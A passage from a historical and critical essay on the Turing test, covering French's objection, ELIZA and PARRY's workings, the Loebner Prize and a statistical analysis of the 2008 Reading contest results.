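Unlike the other critics, Robert French (1990) agreed that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he argued that none would pass. His argument, as Saygin and colleagues report it, is the clearest prediction in this literature that machines would fail the test.

1. Any sufficiently broad set of questions will include some whose answers depend on associations that people absorb, mostly without noticing, over a human life.
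2. A machine that has not experienced the world as people do will not answer those questions as people do.
3. No machine is likely to have such experience in the foreseeable future.
4. Interrogators will therefore be able to identify the machine.

French would have the interrogator ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. Most people would say terrible, though it might suit large air-filled bags for walking on water. "Flugly" sounds right for a teddy bear and wrong for a glamorous film star. The interrogator could also ask the witnesses to rate dry leaves as hiding places, or pens as weapons. French let the interrogator survey people from the same culture beforehand and compare their ratings with those of the witnesses. He also proposed measuring reaction times, because people recognise "salt" as a word faster after "pepper" than after an unrelated word.

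The second premise is the weak one, because a machine may not need to live a human life to learn how people respond to words. French thought that programmers could never supply the answers, because there is no practical limit to the number of made-up names. That is a good objection to a list of answers, but his own explanation of "Flugblogs" suggests another method. He says the name is unappetising because it resembles words such as "ugly", "blob" and "bog". A program that had learned how people use those words might be able to detect the resemblance on its own.

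Donald Michie gave a similar example, asking how to pronounce the plurals of the invented words "platch", "snorp" and "brell". English speakers know at once, though few could explain how. But the ending depends only on the word's last sound, and a programmer could state the rule in a few lines. People's inability to describe a skill does not prevent someone else from describing it. Turing's rules also allowed a go-between to relay the answers, which would hide reaction times.

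In 2008 French's prediction was still open because the contest programs had been too weak to test it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were all easy to detect with "not-very-subtle lines of questioning", so nobody needed to ask them about Flugblogs. The language models that passed in 2025 had not lived human lives, so French was wrong that this would always give a machine away. An interrogator with his survey results would still be harder to fool than most.

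French also concluded that the test detects only human intelligence. He imagined islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They agree that an object can certainly fly if its radar track looks just like a seagull's, and they draw no conclusion if the track looks different. Aeroplanes and sparrows would fail this test, although both can fly. French's point is fair but not much of an objection to Turing, who treated a pass as sufficient for intelligence, not necessary. It does make failing the test weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

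### What hard questions could establish

Dennett defended the test in a 1985 essay that Shieber quotes, calling it "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and defying anyone to improve on it. He thought philosophers had wasted Turing's proposal on "interminable arguing about imaginary counterexamples".

The defence is most convincing as a claim about evidence. It assumes that a suspicious interrogator can ask about anything and base each question on the last answer, and that evasions and stored replies will probably fail under such questioning, especially over many rounds. If a machine keeps passing, the best explanation is that it has the abilities the questions require, which most people would describe as thinking.

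Douglas Stalker objected to an argument of this kind in 1978. He argued that a machine's program, physical structure and surroundings would explain its success better than thought would. Moor replied that the two explanations need not compete, because one could describe the same conversation in terms of ideas or of millions of changes in electrical circuits, and the first description would be easier to understand.

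Shieber explains the disagreement with two comparisons. The critics think of intelligence as being like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child can fake the symptoms to stay home from school. The defenders think of it as being like fluency in Italian, which someone who has spoken the language perfectly for an hour cannot have been faking.

Searle's and Block's arguments do not refute Dennett's position as a claim about strong but fallible evidence, since neither gives a practical way for an unintelligent machine to get through hard questioning. Dennett's position does depend on the questioning being hard. ELIZA fooled some people for long periods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the test requires a machine to survive questions from someone who knows that one witness is a machine. Dennett's defence implies that simple tricks will fail against a good interrogator,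 but not how long it will take to invent something better.

### A poor goal for research

By the 1990s some researchers had a different complaint. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that trying to pass the test was a distraction from useful work. Saygin and colleagues give the substance of their case:

1. Artificial intelligence research should produce machines that are useful to people.
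2. To pass the test, a machine must imitate a person, even where imitation makes it less useful.
3. Useful machines need not work or behave as people do.
4. Researchers should therefore give up passing the test as a goal.

Hayes and Ford compared the test to early attempts to build flying machines by copying birds. They said that even someone who wanted to understand human thought had no reason to define all cognition by the human kind. They wanted to move the test "from textbooks to the history books". Blay Whitby (1996) made the same comparison and blamed the misreading of Turing's paper as a practical definition of intelligence.

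One could reply that most of what a machine needs for a good conversation, such as following a change of subject, would be useful anyway, and that only the effort spent on disguise is wasted. The disguise may also be easy to remove. Saygin and colleagues note that if a machine passes by pretending to be slow at arithmetic, its programmers can later remove the pretence. But this reply supports research on conversation and gives little reason to make passing the test a goal. Even Moor, who valued the test as evidence, admitted that it was of little use in guiding research. The test can therefore still be criticized as a goal, even if a pass would be impressive, as Dennett believed.

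Hayes and Ford thought that passing would be hard, though they did not say that machines would never do it, and they asked why anyone should bother. By then most researchers seem to have agreed, at least in practice, that it was not worth the effort, although the evidence is indirect and does not include a count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leading figures in the field often called the Loebner Prize an embarrassment. Entrants designed their programs only to win the minor prize for the year's best entry, with no thought that their methods might lead to a real pass. The eighteen years from 1990 to 2008 therefore probably included far fewer years of serious attempts to pass the test.

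## How the programs worked, from ELIZA to the chatbots of 2008

Most chatbots built between 1966 and 2008 searched the interrogator's message for familiar words, then printed a reply that their authors had prepared for those words. Later programs stored far more replies and played livelier characters, and at least one collected its replies from its users.

### One sentence through ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to dispel the illusion that his program ELIZA created. In his 1966 paper, *ELIZA*, he wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". ELIZA is a general tool for rearranging sentences, and a separate script supplies the keywords and replies. In the best-known script, the program plays a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements back into questions. The largest script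 Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother." The published script shows how ELIZA reaches its answer.

1. **Ranking the keywords.** The program reads from left to right and looks up each word. It finds "perhaps", "I" and "my". In the script, "my" has a rank of 2 and the others have none, so "my" takes priority.
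2. **Swapping the pronouns.** During the same pass, the program changes "I" to "you" and "my" to "your". The sentence becomes "Perhaps you could learn to get along with your mother."
3. **Decomposition.** The program tries the templates listed under "my". The first one fits any sentence in which "your" comes somewhere before a word tagged as a family member. It cuts the sentence into the words before "your", "your" itself, anything in between, "mother", and anything after that.
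4. **Reassembly.** Four replies belong to this template. The program prints the first, "Tell me more about your family", and notes that it has used it.

The user's next line, "My mother takes care of me", fits the same template, so ELIZA moves on to the second reply. To produce it, the program only has to copy the words after "mother", change "me" to "you", and put them after "Who else in your family". The result, "Who else in your family takes care of you", reads like the remark of an attentive listener.

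Some of the keyword ranks reflect shrewd guesses about people. Given "I know everybody laughed at me", a program that acted on the first keyword, "I", would produce something dull about what the user claims to know. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because he reasoned that people who say "everybody" are usually thinking of someone specific, and ELIZA could then ask who.

When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints either a stock remark such as "Please go on" or a sentence from a small memory. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program stores a reworded copy of the user's sentence in that memory. Near the end of the sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", which isn't in the script. ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here", which the user had mentioned at the start. The effect is impressive, but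 ELIZA has no record of the boyfriend beyond that stored sentence, which it deletes after printing.

ELIZA is easy to break. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) restored an early version from a printout in Weizenbaum's papers and ran it on a simulated 1960s computer. When they typed "your foot itches", it replied "Why are you concerned over my foot itches". The template for that reply is meant for cases where the name of a thing follows "your", but the program cannot distinguish a thing from a statement. This version also crashed when anyone typed a number, because it treated the number as a location in the computer's memory, so the addition sum among Turing's sample questions would have crashed it.

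Weizenbaum identified a deeper limit in ELIZA, which discards nearly everything it is told. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told. If a man says that he isn't married and later mentions his wife, a listener might conclude that he is widowed or divorced, but ELIZA would ask him to tell it more about his family.

ELIZA's role as a therapist hid much of its ignorance. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. Users likewise credited ELIZA with knowledge it lacked, and Weizenbaum found it very hard to convince some of them that it wasn't human.

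### PARRY's fear, anger and mistrust

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, at Stanford University, gave his program the patient's role instead. The chatbot, PARRY, simulated a man with paranoid delusions. Colby wanted to test a theory of paranoia, and a program that behaved like a patient would be evidence for the theory.

Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, invented a 28-year-old post office clerk who lives alone and bets on horses. He has attacked a bookmaker in a quarrel over a bet, and he now fears that gangsters will take revenge. The program keeps three numbers on a scale from 0 to 20, labelled fear, anger and mistrust. Physical threats raise fear. Insults and attempts at control raise anger, and a rise in either number also raises mistrust. Each kind of provocation has its own percentage, *r*, which the program applies to the distance remaining to the top of the scale:

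new level = old level + *r* × (20 − old level)

If *r* is 40%, a first insult raises anger from 0 to 8, and a second raises it from 8 to 12.8. After each exchange, anger drops by 1 and fear by 0.3, but mistrust drops by only 0.05, towards a base level that rises with every provocation. A tactless interviewer therefore leaves the patient more suspicious than before. A compliment lowers the numbers when mistrust is low but raises anger when mistrust is high. Colby and colleagues admitted that they had chosen the values somewhat arbitrarily.

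To choose a reply, the program first scans the interviewer's sentence for sensitive material in a fixed order. It looks for a hint that the patient is mentally ill, then for the Mafia, then for sore points such as his looks or his family. It then looks for topics that lead towards the Mafia, such as the police, and finally for remarks about how he and the interviewer regard each other. If it finds none of these, it checks the numbers for fear and anger. High fear makes it question the interviewer's motives or, in extreme cases, end the interview. High anger with less fear produces a hostile remark. The program tries to answer an ordinary question only when both are low, by matching words such as "work" or "parents" to its stock of facts about the clerk.

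PARRY has no grammar, and it often fails to recognise a question. In one interview, the interviewer asks what the Mafia has against the patient. The program finds no answer, so it prints the next delusion on its list, "They are out to get me", which sounds like an answer. The interviewer then asks whether he is sure of all this. The program's fear and anger levels jump, and it replies, "You don't believe me?"

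Colby and colleagues were frank about how much simulating paranoia helped their program. In their theory, a paranoid listener seizes on threatening words and ignores the context, as a keyword program does. A man obsessed with the Mafia can bring any conversation back to it, and psychiatrists will recognise the rigidity as a symptom. An early version gave so many irrelevant replies that three clinicians mistook the programming fault for brain damage. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, traced these replies to the program's poor grasp of language.

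### What the psychiatrists could not tell

That paper describes the first formal test. Psychiatrists interviewed a real patient from a locked ward and the program, in turn, by teletype, and rated how paranoid each one was. Nobody told them that a computer was involved. The program had a weak version, which was suspicious, and a strong version, which had full delusions about the Mafia. One of the researchers corrected the psychiatrists' spelling mistakes before the program read them, which was help the human patients did not need. Colby and colleagues concluded that the program's interviews resembled the patients' closely enough to count as a successful simulation.

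Rating a patient's paranoia is a different task from detecting a machine. Colby and colleagues had learned not to mention the computer beforehand, because interviewers who knew about it asked questions designed to expose a program, which are the questions the Turing test is meant to allow.

The better-known test did ask people to find the machine, but they could only read. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, had eight psychiatrists each interview a patient and the program, again without knowing that one was a program. They then posted transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in the pair was with a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right, or 51%. They sent the same pairs to 100 members of a computing society, in case people who knew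 about programs would do better. Of the 67 who answered, 32 were right, or 48%. (Some later accounts give 48% as the psychiatrists' score, apparently by confusing the two groups.)

Both results are close to the 50% that guessing would produce, though with only 41 answers the true figure for psychiatrists could lie between about 36% and 66%. This was not a pass, because the interviewers did not know that a machine was involved and the people who did know could not question it. Colby and Hilf thought that an ideal test would let informed experts conduct the interviews themselves, and they said that their 1971 program would fail it. In 1979 Colby, Jon Heiser and other colleagues published a further study of whether psychiatrists could distinguish the simulation from the real thing.

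Critics called PARRY's pattern matching naive. Colby's group replied in 1974 that programs that analysed the grammar of each sentence were too fragile for unrestricted conversation, whereas a pattern matcher could skip words it did not recognise and still respond. Pattern matching was a reasonable choice with the tools of the time, which helps explain why so many later chatbots relied on it too.

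### Bigger libraries and borrowed lines

ELIZA's method spread partly because it was easy to copy. The programmer Bernie Cosell wrote a version that circulated among universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed another version, only a couple of pages long. According to Lane and colleagues, hundreds of imitations followed, in a wide range of programming languages.

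ALICE, which Richard Wallace launched in 1995, is a much larger descendant of ELIZA. Each of its rules pairs a pattern with a reply. A pattern may include a wildcard that stands for any words, so a single rule can deal with every sentence beginning "My name is". A rule can also pass a sentence to another rule, so "Who are you" and "Tell me your name" can get the same answer. Wallace and his collaborators eventually wrote tens of thousands of rules by hand. This made ALICE much harder to stump with common remarks than ELIZA, but someone still had to anticipate each way of phrasing a question.

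Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky avoided much of that labour by storing what people typed to it, so its library grew with every conversation. When a user typed something, the program searched its earlier conversations for a similar moment and reused what a person had said at that point. The replies sounded human because humans had written them, but because they came from many different people, the program could claim to be a schoolboy in one reply and mention a husband in the next. Block's imaginary machine picks from a complete table of sensible conversations, whereas Jabberwacky had only a tiny, haphazard collection, and nothing guaranteed that it was sensible.

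Other developers put more effort into character. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began developing the chatbot Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It plays a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, in Ukraine, with a pet guinea pig. Veselov chose the age because a boy of 13 knows some things but can't be expected to know everything. A judge who believes the boy is writing in a foreign language will also forgive his mistakes in English.

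Elbot, the winner in 2008, plays a sarcastic robot. This can work for a program that is supposed to pass for a person because people also joke about being robots, especially when a stranger is trying to find out whether they are one. Colby and colleagues had found in 1971 that ordinary judges in informal trials could not distinguish a program that understood little from a person who joked or played games instead of answering straightforwardly. A silly answer is therefore not proof that the respondent is a machine.

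### Shared tricks and shared failures

All these characters let a program avoid questions. ELIZA's therapist script has nine replies for the keyword "what", all of them questions, such as "Why do you ask" or "What answer would please you most". It uses the same nine for "how" and "when", so it contains no information for answering such questions.

Some programs also steered the interrogator towards prepared material. PARRY had eight topics, arranged so that each led to another and eventually to the Mafia. Huma Shah (2009), who organised the 2008 contest with Warwick, reports in *2008 Loebner Prize* that one entry went further and invited judges to ask it "Which is larger? An orange or the moon". When a judge asked instead about "a house or a mouse", the program got it wrong, because it had an answer to one question about size but no general way of comparing sizes. Shah took the failure as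 a case of Lovelace's objection, since the program could do only what its developer had told it to do.

Goostman could combine several devices in a couple of lines. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked a later version how many legs a camel has. It answered between two and four, perhaps three, with a smiling face, and added that it still did not know what Aaronson did for a living. A boy might well joke and change the subject like this, but the program gave almost exactly the same answer when Aaronson asked about an ant two questions later. It also did not answer when asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger.

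Turing's rules do not forbid these tricks. Saygin and colleagues prefer to call them deception rather than cheating, because deception is the point of the game. They suggest that Turing may have thought of tricks as a finishing touch for a machine that could already handle the more important parts of human thought. Tricks made up a large part of the chatbots, which often had little else to use when a judge insisted on an answer.

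Memory was a common weakness. Scott Jensen, a marketer who helped judge the preliminary round in 2008, described a simple test in a comment on Shah's article. He told each of the 11 programs that competed over the web that his car was red and immediately asked what colour it was. Three answered correctly. When he asked again later in the conversation, without repeating the fact, only Goostman answered correctly.

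### How much had changed

In *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, the organisers, Shah and Warwick, describe a "considerable improvement" over ELIZA. They write that the newer programs could recall things, share information and disclose personal interests.

This is a fair description of the conversations. ELIZA's therapist has no interests to disclose, and Weizenbaum's script could not have remembered the red car as Goostman did. But ELIZA is a low standard of comparison. PARRY could already give its name, age and job in 1971, and it would talk about the racetrack if an interviewer let it. The main gains over PARRY by 2008 were much larger stores of replies and, in a few programs, the ability to remember a fact.

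The programs' method had changed less than their conversations had. In 2008 Goostman and Elbot, like ELIZA, still depended mainly on replies that people had written in advance for sentences they expected. Improving such a program meant writing more replies, and each one helped only with the remarks it covered. A rule about oranges and the moon did not help with a question about houses and mice. Jabberwacky departed from this method by taking its replies from data instead of from its author. Even so, it could only repeat what people had said before, and could not combine what it had stored into an answer to a new question.

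Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that one of ELIZA's main purposes so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, but that a program meant for effective communication would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that people could correct them and it could learn. A contest gives developers the opposite incentive, since judges soon recognize a program that keeps admitting confusion as a machine. Few people were paid to try anything more ambitious. When critics spoke of "zero progress" after the 2008 contest, Shah replied that the hobbyists who built the programs received no money from research councils, and blamed academics who wrote about Turing's game but did nothing to encourage anyone to build a machine that could win it.

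## The Loebner Prize and the result of 2008

The chatbots of the 1990s and 2000s mostly met their judges at the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1991. Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theatre equipment in New York, agreed in 1990 to pay for the contest, and the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a psychology research centre in Massachusetts, was to run it. According to Bishop, Loebner pledged $100,000 and a solid gold medal for the first program whose replies nobody could tell from a human's. The author of the best program each year would get a bronze medal and a cash prize, which was $1,500 in 1991 and $3,000 in 2008.

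Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reports that Loebner required the organisers only to hold a contest every year and award a prize each time. The best entry would therefore win, however poor it was.

### The rules of 1991

The prize committee, headed by Dennett and with Weizenbaum among its members, spent almost two years planning the first contest. It accepted early on that no existing program could pass the test as Turing had described it, so it made two concessions to give the programs a chance. Judges had to keep to a single topic with each witness, human or machine, and to talk as they naturally would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Dennett had warned in 1985 that limits on the judges' questions lead people to overestimate programs drastically.

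Shieber, a referee at the contest, says the committee and referees had trouble deciding what counted as natural. They tried asking what someone might say to a stranger in the next seat on a plane. A traveller to Washington could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. It would be odd to ask about marmosets in Washington but reasonable to ask about marmosets in the Washington zoo, though one referee thought even this strayed from the topic of the city.

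Each judge ranked the witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The average rank alone decided who won the prize, while the lines showed how many judges each program had fooled.

The contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991, with ten judges who had answered a newspaper advertisement. The organisers had planned for six programs and four human witnesses, but computer faults delayed the start by almost two hours and left only two of the humans. The organisers also cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won after five judges took it for a person. A program by Colby, the creator of PARRY, discussed relationship problems and fooled two judges, and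 a program simulating a seven-year-old fooled one. In total, the judges mistook a program for a person in eight of 60 verdicts, or 13%. On average, they ranked both humans above all six programs.

The two missing humans may have caused some of those mistakes. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were people, and exactly two were. A judge who mistook one of them for a machine therefore had to call a program human to follow the instructions. Epstein, the contest's organiser, replied that the instructions could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one real person. Shieber answered that those two cases were his point, since they would make up a quarter of all the mistakes.

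### Springs on their shoes

Shieber's main complaint was that the rules rewarded tricks. A program that changes the subject for no reason looks broken if its topic is burgundy, but not if its topic is whimsical conversation. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this was trickery, which the rules forbade, so Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which they also forbade. Shieber thought Weintraub thoroughly deserved to win for finding such a loophole. Weintraub later advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test, and apparently stopped after Dennett threatened a lawsuit on the committee's behalf.

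Limiting the topic did not make the test much simpler either. Shieber distinguished a subject, such as finance, from a task, such as withdrawing money from an account. A programmer can build and test a system for a narrow task, but a conversation about one subject can still require knowledge of almost anything. One judge asked the Shakespeare expert why people called Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The question alarmed the referees watching over the expert's shoulder. She cited his brooding and coolly returned to Shakespeare, though Shieber wondered whether the conversation had ever left the subject.

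Shieber also argued that a prize helps only when the goal lies just beyond the technology of the day. His model was the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which a British industrialist founded in 1959 and a team led by Paul MacCready won in 1977. The winners needed great engineering skill but no new basic science. Shieber then imagined a human-powered flight contest in 1492, with a yearly prize for whoever gets highest. The first winner has springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, so everyone builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Meanwhile, Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will matter in the long run but would not have helped anyone jump higher.

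The joke was aimed at Epstein, who had said after the 1991 contest that there had been little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Jason Hutchens, who won in 1996, later made a similar point as a competitor. *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) quotes his advice to future entrants never to try anything innovative, because nobody who had done so had ever won.

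Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called the contest a publicity stunt that did not help the field. In 1995 he offered a prize to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor, because the contest was due to end when somebody won the grand prize, and the winner would then have a claim on Minsky's money too.

According to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016), Loebner's serious answer to Shieber was that the field needed the contest to measure its state of the art. The best programs did not enter, however, which weakens this defence. Shieber noted that almost all the entrants were amateurs, and he thought researchers stayed away because trying to win the prize would take time away from advancing the field. Shah and Warwick add that there was more money to be made on the internet,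 citing CyberLover, a program that flirted with people online to get their personal information.

The organisers responded to the complaint about restrictions by letting judges raise any subject and ask trick questions from 1995 onwards. This closed Weintraub's loophole, although he won again that year. The organisers kept the rule that somebody must win every year.

### Changing formats and falling scores

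Lifting the restrictions was one of several changes to the contest. Judges at first questioned one witness at a time, but from 2004 they questioned a human and a program side by side. The time allowed and the number of judges also varied.

| Contest | Conversation | Time | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | One witness at a time, one topic each | About 7 minutes per witness | 10 |
| 2003 | One witness at a time, any topic | 5 minutes per witness | 9 |
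| 2004–2007 | Human and program side by side, any topic | More than 20 minutes per pair | 4 each year |
| 2008 final | Two witnesses side by side, any topic | 5 minutes per pair | 12 for each program |

The highest score that any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. Shah blamed the format rather than the programs. In 2003, a judge rated the winning program "probably a human" after five minutes with one witness at a time. In 2004, the judges had four times as long and could compare each program with a real person on the other half of the screen.

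This is a good explanation of why programs did worse after 2003, but it doesn't explain the fall between 2004 and 2006, because the contest already used long, paired conversations in 2004. In 2006 Loebner changed the display to show each character as it arrived, which gave judges a chance to recognise a program by its typing. The panel also changed, and with only four judges, the top score could depend on one person's generosity. The 20-point fall is therefore weak evidence that the programs had got worse.

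Warwick's impressions are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to MIT Technology Review's *How to Be Human* (2006), he was disappointed by how little the programs had improved since he last judged them in 2001, and noticed that none could keep a conversation going for long. But the later programs faced a harder test, because he had questioned one witness at a time in 2001 and had 25 minutes and a human for comparison in 2006. Loebner was also disappointed and said he did not expect anyone to pass in his lifetime.

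Hardly anyone would pay for better programs or a better contest. The 1991 event received $80,000 in grants from the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation, over 50 times the prize money. By the 2000s Loebner was paying for the prizes, but hosts had to find the money for rooms, equipment and staff. No host came forward after the University of Surrey held the contest in 2003, so Loebner held it in his own apartment in 2004, and again in 2005 and 2007. Shah says that Google, IBM, Microsoft and Richard Branson of Virgin all declined to contribute, and contrasts this with the $1 million that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had put into a challenge for driverless vehicles. The 2007 Loebner contest had only three entries, and the winner received $2,250.

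### Reading, 12 October 2008

Warwick and Shah brought the eighteenth contest to the University of Reading and redesigned it. They did not think the programs were ready for 20 minutes beside a human, so they allowed five minutes, the time in Turing's forecast. Like the committee in 1991, they made the test easier to suit the programs.

They also had a scientific argument for short conversations, which Shah and Warwick set out in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* (2016). Willis and Todorov had found that people form an impression of a stranger's likeability or competence after seeing a face for a tenth of a second. Albrechtsen, Meissner and Susa had found that students who watched 15-second clips of confessions were better at telling true ones from false ones than students who watched 60-second clips. Shah and Warwick wanted to find out whether first impressions of typed conversation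 were just as reliable. The analogy is loose, because a face or a clip provides a lot of information at once, while a judge has to get it from a chatbot one question at a time.

The preliminary round, in June and July, was a two-party test. More than 100 judges aged 8 to 64 questioned 13 programs, 11 of them over the web, which the contest had not allowed before. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests*, say they invited the six programs that most often scored 50 or more for conversational ability. According to IOL's *UK university holds AI test*, one of these, ALICE, dropped out because of trouble setting it up in time. That left Elbot, Eugene Goostman, Jabberwacky, Ultra Hal and Brother Jerome.

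In the final, each of 24 judges sat at a split screen and questioned four pairs of hidden witnesses, for 96 paired conversations. Each of the five programs appeared beside a human in 12 of these, 60 in total. In another 24, both witnesses were human. The remaining 12 must have been the machine pairs, which the organisers put in the places left free by ALICE. The developers of Elbot and Goostman had agreed to let their programs take part in these pairs.

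The judges did not know that some pairs were two humans or two machines. Warwick and Shah had included these pairs so that judges would pay attention to each witness and not name one human and one machine every time. Turing had wanted real men among the witnesses in 1952 for much the same reason. After each conversation, the judge said whether one, both or neither of the witnesses was a machine. Because a judge at Reading could call both witnesses human, the 50% expected from guessing in a strict three-party test is only a rough guide to reading the scores.

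The organisers asked the human witnesses to be themselves and to convince the judges that they were human. But in one all-human pair, a judge asked a young foreign student about his favourite film. He returned this question and several others instead of answering them, and the judge concluded that he was a machine. In 12 of the 24 all-human pairs, judges recognised a person as human but got the person's sex wrong.

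Elbot convinced three of its 12 judges that it was human and won the bronze medal. *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test* reports that Warwick announced a success rate of 20% when he arrived at that day's symposium and later raised it to 25%. Goostman, the runner-up, convinced one judge. Accounts of the other three programs differ. *Machine Almost Passes the Turing Test* (Science 2.0, 2008) reports that all five programs fooled at least one judge, but in another tally Ultra Hal fooled one and Jabberwacky and Brother Jerome fooled none. *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* (Strickland, 2008) quotes Warwick telling reporters that the machines were now "fooling some of the people some of the time".

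### Three judges out of twelve

A score based on 12 verdicts is a very rough estimate of how often a program would fool judges in the long run. Suppose that Elbot had the same chance *p* of fooling each judge, and that the judges decided independently. The probability that exactly *k* of the 12 took it for human is then

C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*)

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 12. The exact 95% interval contains the values of *p* that fit reasonably well with a result of three. It runs from about 5% to about 57%. If Elbot's true deception rate had been at the bottom of this range, three or more judges would have been fooled only about 2.5% of the time. At the top, three or fewer would have been equally unlikely.

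The interval includes both the 30% mark and 50%. A program that exactly met Turing's forecast, truly fooling 30% of judges, would still miss the mark in about 49% of such contests by fooling three or fewer of the 12. A change in one judge's verdict would have moved Elbot's score down to 17% or up to 33%, past the mark.

One of Elbot's three successes could easily have gone the other way. Shah (2009), in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a journalist from The Times took Elbot for human and judged the woman paired with it, who was not a native speaker of English, to be the machine. He made the same mistake when she was paired with Goostman, which was Goostman's only success. Shah was right that Turing had not required native speakers, but Elbot's success with this judge may have owed as much to the woman's English as to the program's.

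Elbot's headline score was also the highest of five. If the programs together fooled five to seven judges in their 60 conversations, each held alongside one with a human, the overall rate was 8% to 12%. If every program had a true rate of 10% and all the verdicts were independent, there would still be a 44% chance that at least one of the five fooled three or more judges. Elbot may have been better than the others, but its score would not be surprising even if it wasn't.

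Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points either way would have taken nearly 300 verdicts on Elbot alone. Shah acknowledged that a larger sample would have been better but said it would have needed more time and money. She also pointed out that having 12 judges was an improvement on earlier years. The contests from 2004 to 2007 had four judges each, so a program could reach 25% by fooling just one of them.

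### Quarrels between judges and organisers

Scott Jensen, the marketer who had tried the red-car question in the preliminary round, did not believe that any of the programs could pass for human. He suspected that the format of the final had helped them, because a judge had to keep track of two conversations at once. Shah replied that pairing was harder for the judge but also harder for the program, because the judge could compare it with a real person. That comparison helps the judge, but splitting five minutes between two conversations leaves little time to make it.

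The philosopher Luciano Floridi and several colleagues judged in the final. Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009) wrote in *Turing's Imitation Game* that a couple of questions were usually enough to expose a machine, and they gave the programs a score of zero. Floridi asked whose hand he would be holding if he and the witness shook hands. Others asked whether Oxford is north of London if London is south of Oxford, or asked the witness to name three things one could do with a telephone.

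Floridi and colleagues thought that some programs had succeeded because other judges wasted their questions. "Are you a computer?" is useless because a person and a program can both say no. "What do you do for a living?" is also useless because any programmer will have prepared a reply. The witness can answer a good question only by understanding it, and the answer makes a large difference to what the judge believes. They also saw no reason to leave the judging to untrained people, and compared this with the far stricter procedures for testing a nuclear power station. They suggested running the contest like a chess tournament, with games ranging from a single question to seven hours.

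Their advice on questions is sound. The complaint about untrained judges is a complaint about Turing's own design, since he had specified an average interrogator. Shah also defended lay judges on the grounds that everyone would have to live with intelligent machines and should have a say in what those machines were like.

The organisers replied in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) that Floridi's group, which had taken part in nine of the 96 tests, had mistaken a machine for a human and a human for a machine. They said the group had not noticed these mistakes and had then written as if its identifications were correct. The group's combined success rate was under 56%, consistent with five correct out of nine. Nine tests are too few to show that the philosophers were poor judges, since the exact 95% interval for five out of nine runs from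 21% to 86%. But several mistakes in nine tests undermine the claim that a couple of questions were usually enough.

The surviving records also contradict Floridi and colleagues' claim that Jabberwacky failed a question about how many CDs would fit in a jewellery box. In the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008), the judge puts that question only to the human witness, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges. The judge asks the program how it would hang a painting, given a pair of shoes and a toothbrush, and it replies, "If I could, I wouldn't." The error is minor, and Jabberwacky still does poorly. When the judge asks what is wrong with a sentence about the four capitals of the UK, it answers that the fourth Gospel is the best. In five minutes, the judge asks the program only five questions and Hodges only three.

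The organisers' reply therefore undermined the philosophers' confidence in their own judging more than it did their low opinion of the programs. A program that understands nothing can fool a judge, especially in a conversation of only three or four exchanges.

Floridi and colleagues went further, writing that "after half a century of failures and more or less zero progress" people should seriously reconsider whether true artificial intelligence was feasible. This comes closer to the argument from elapsed time than Wilkes's 1992 remark, because they took the length of the failure as a reason for doubt about the future. Their doubt also rested on the belief that computers only manipulate symbols and that any meaning is in the eye of the human reader, an objection that would have applied equally well in 1950.

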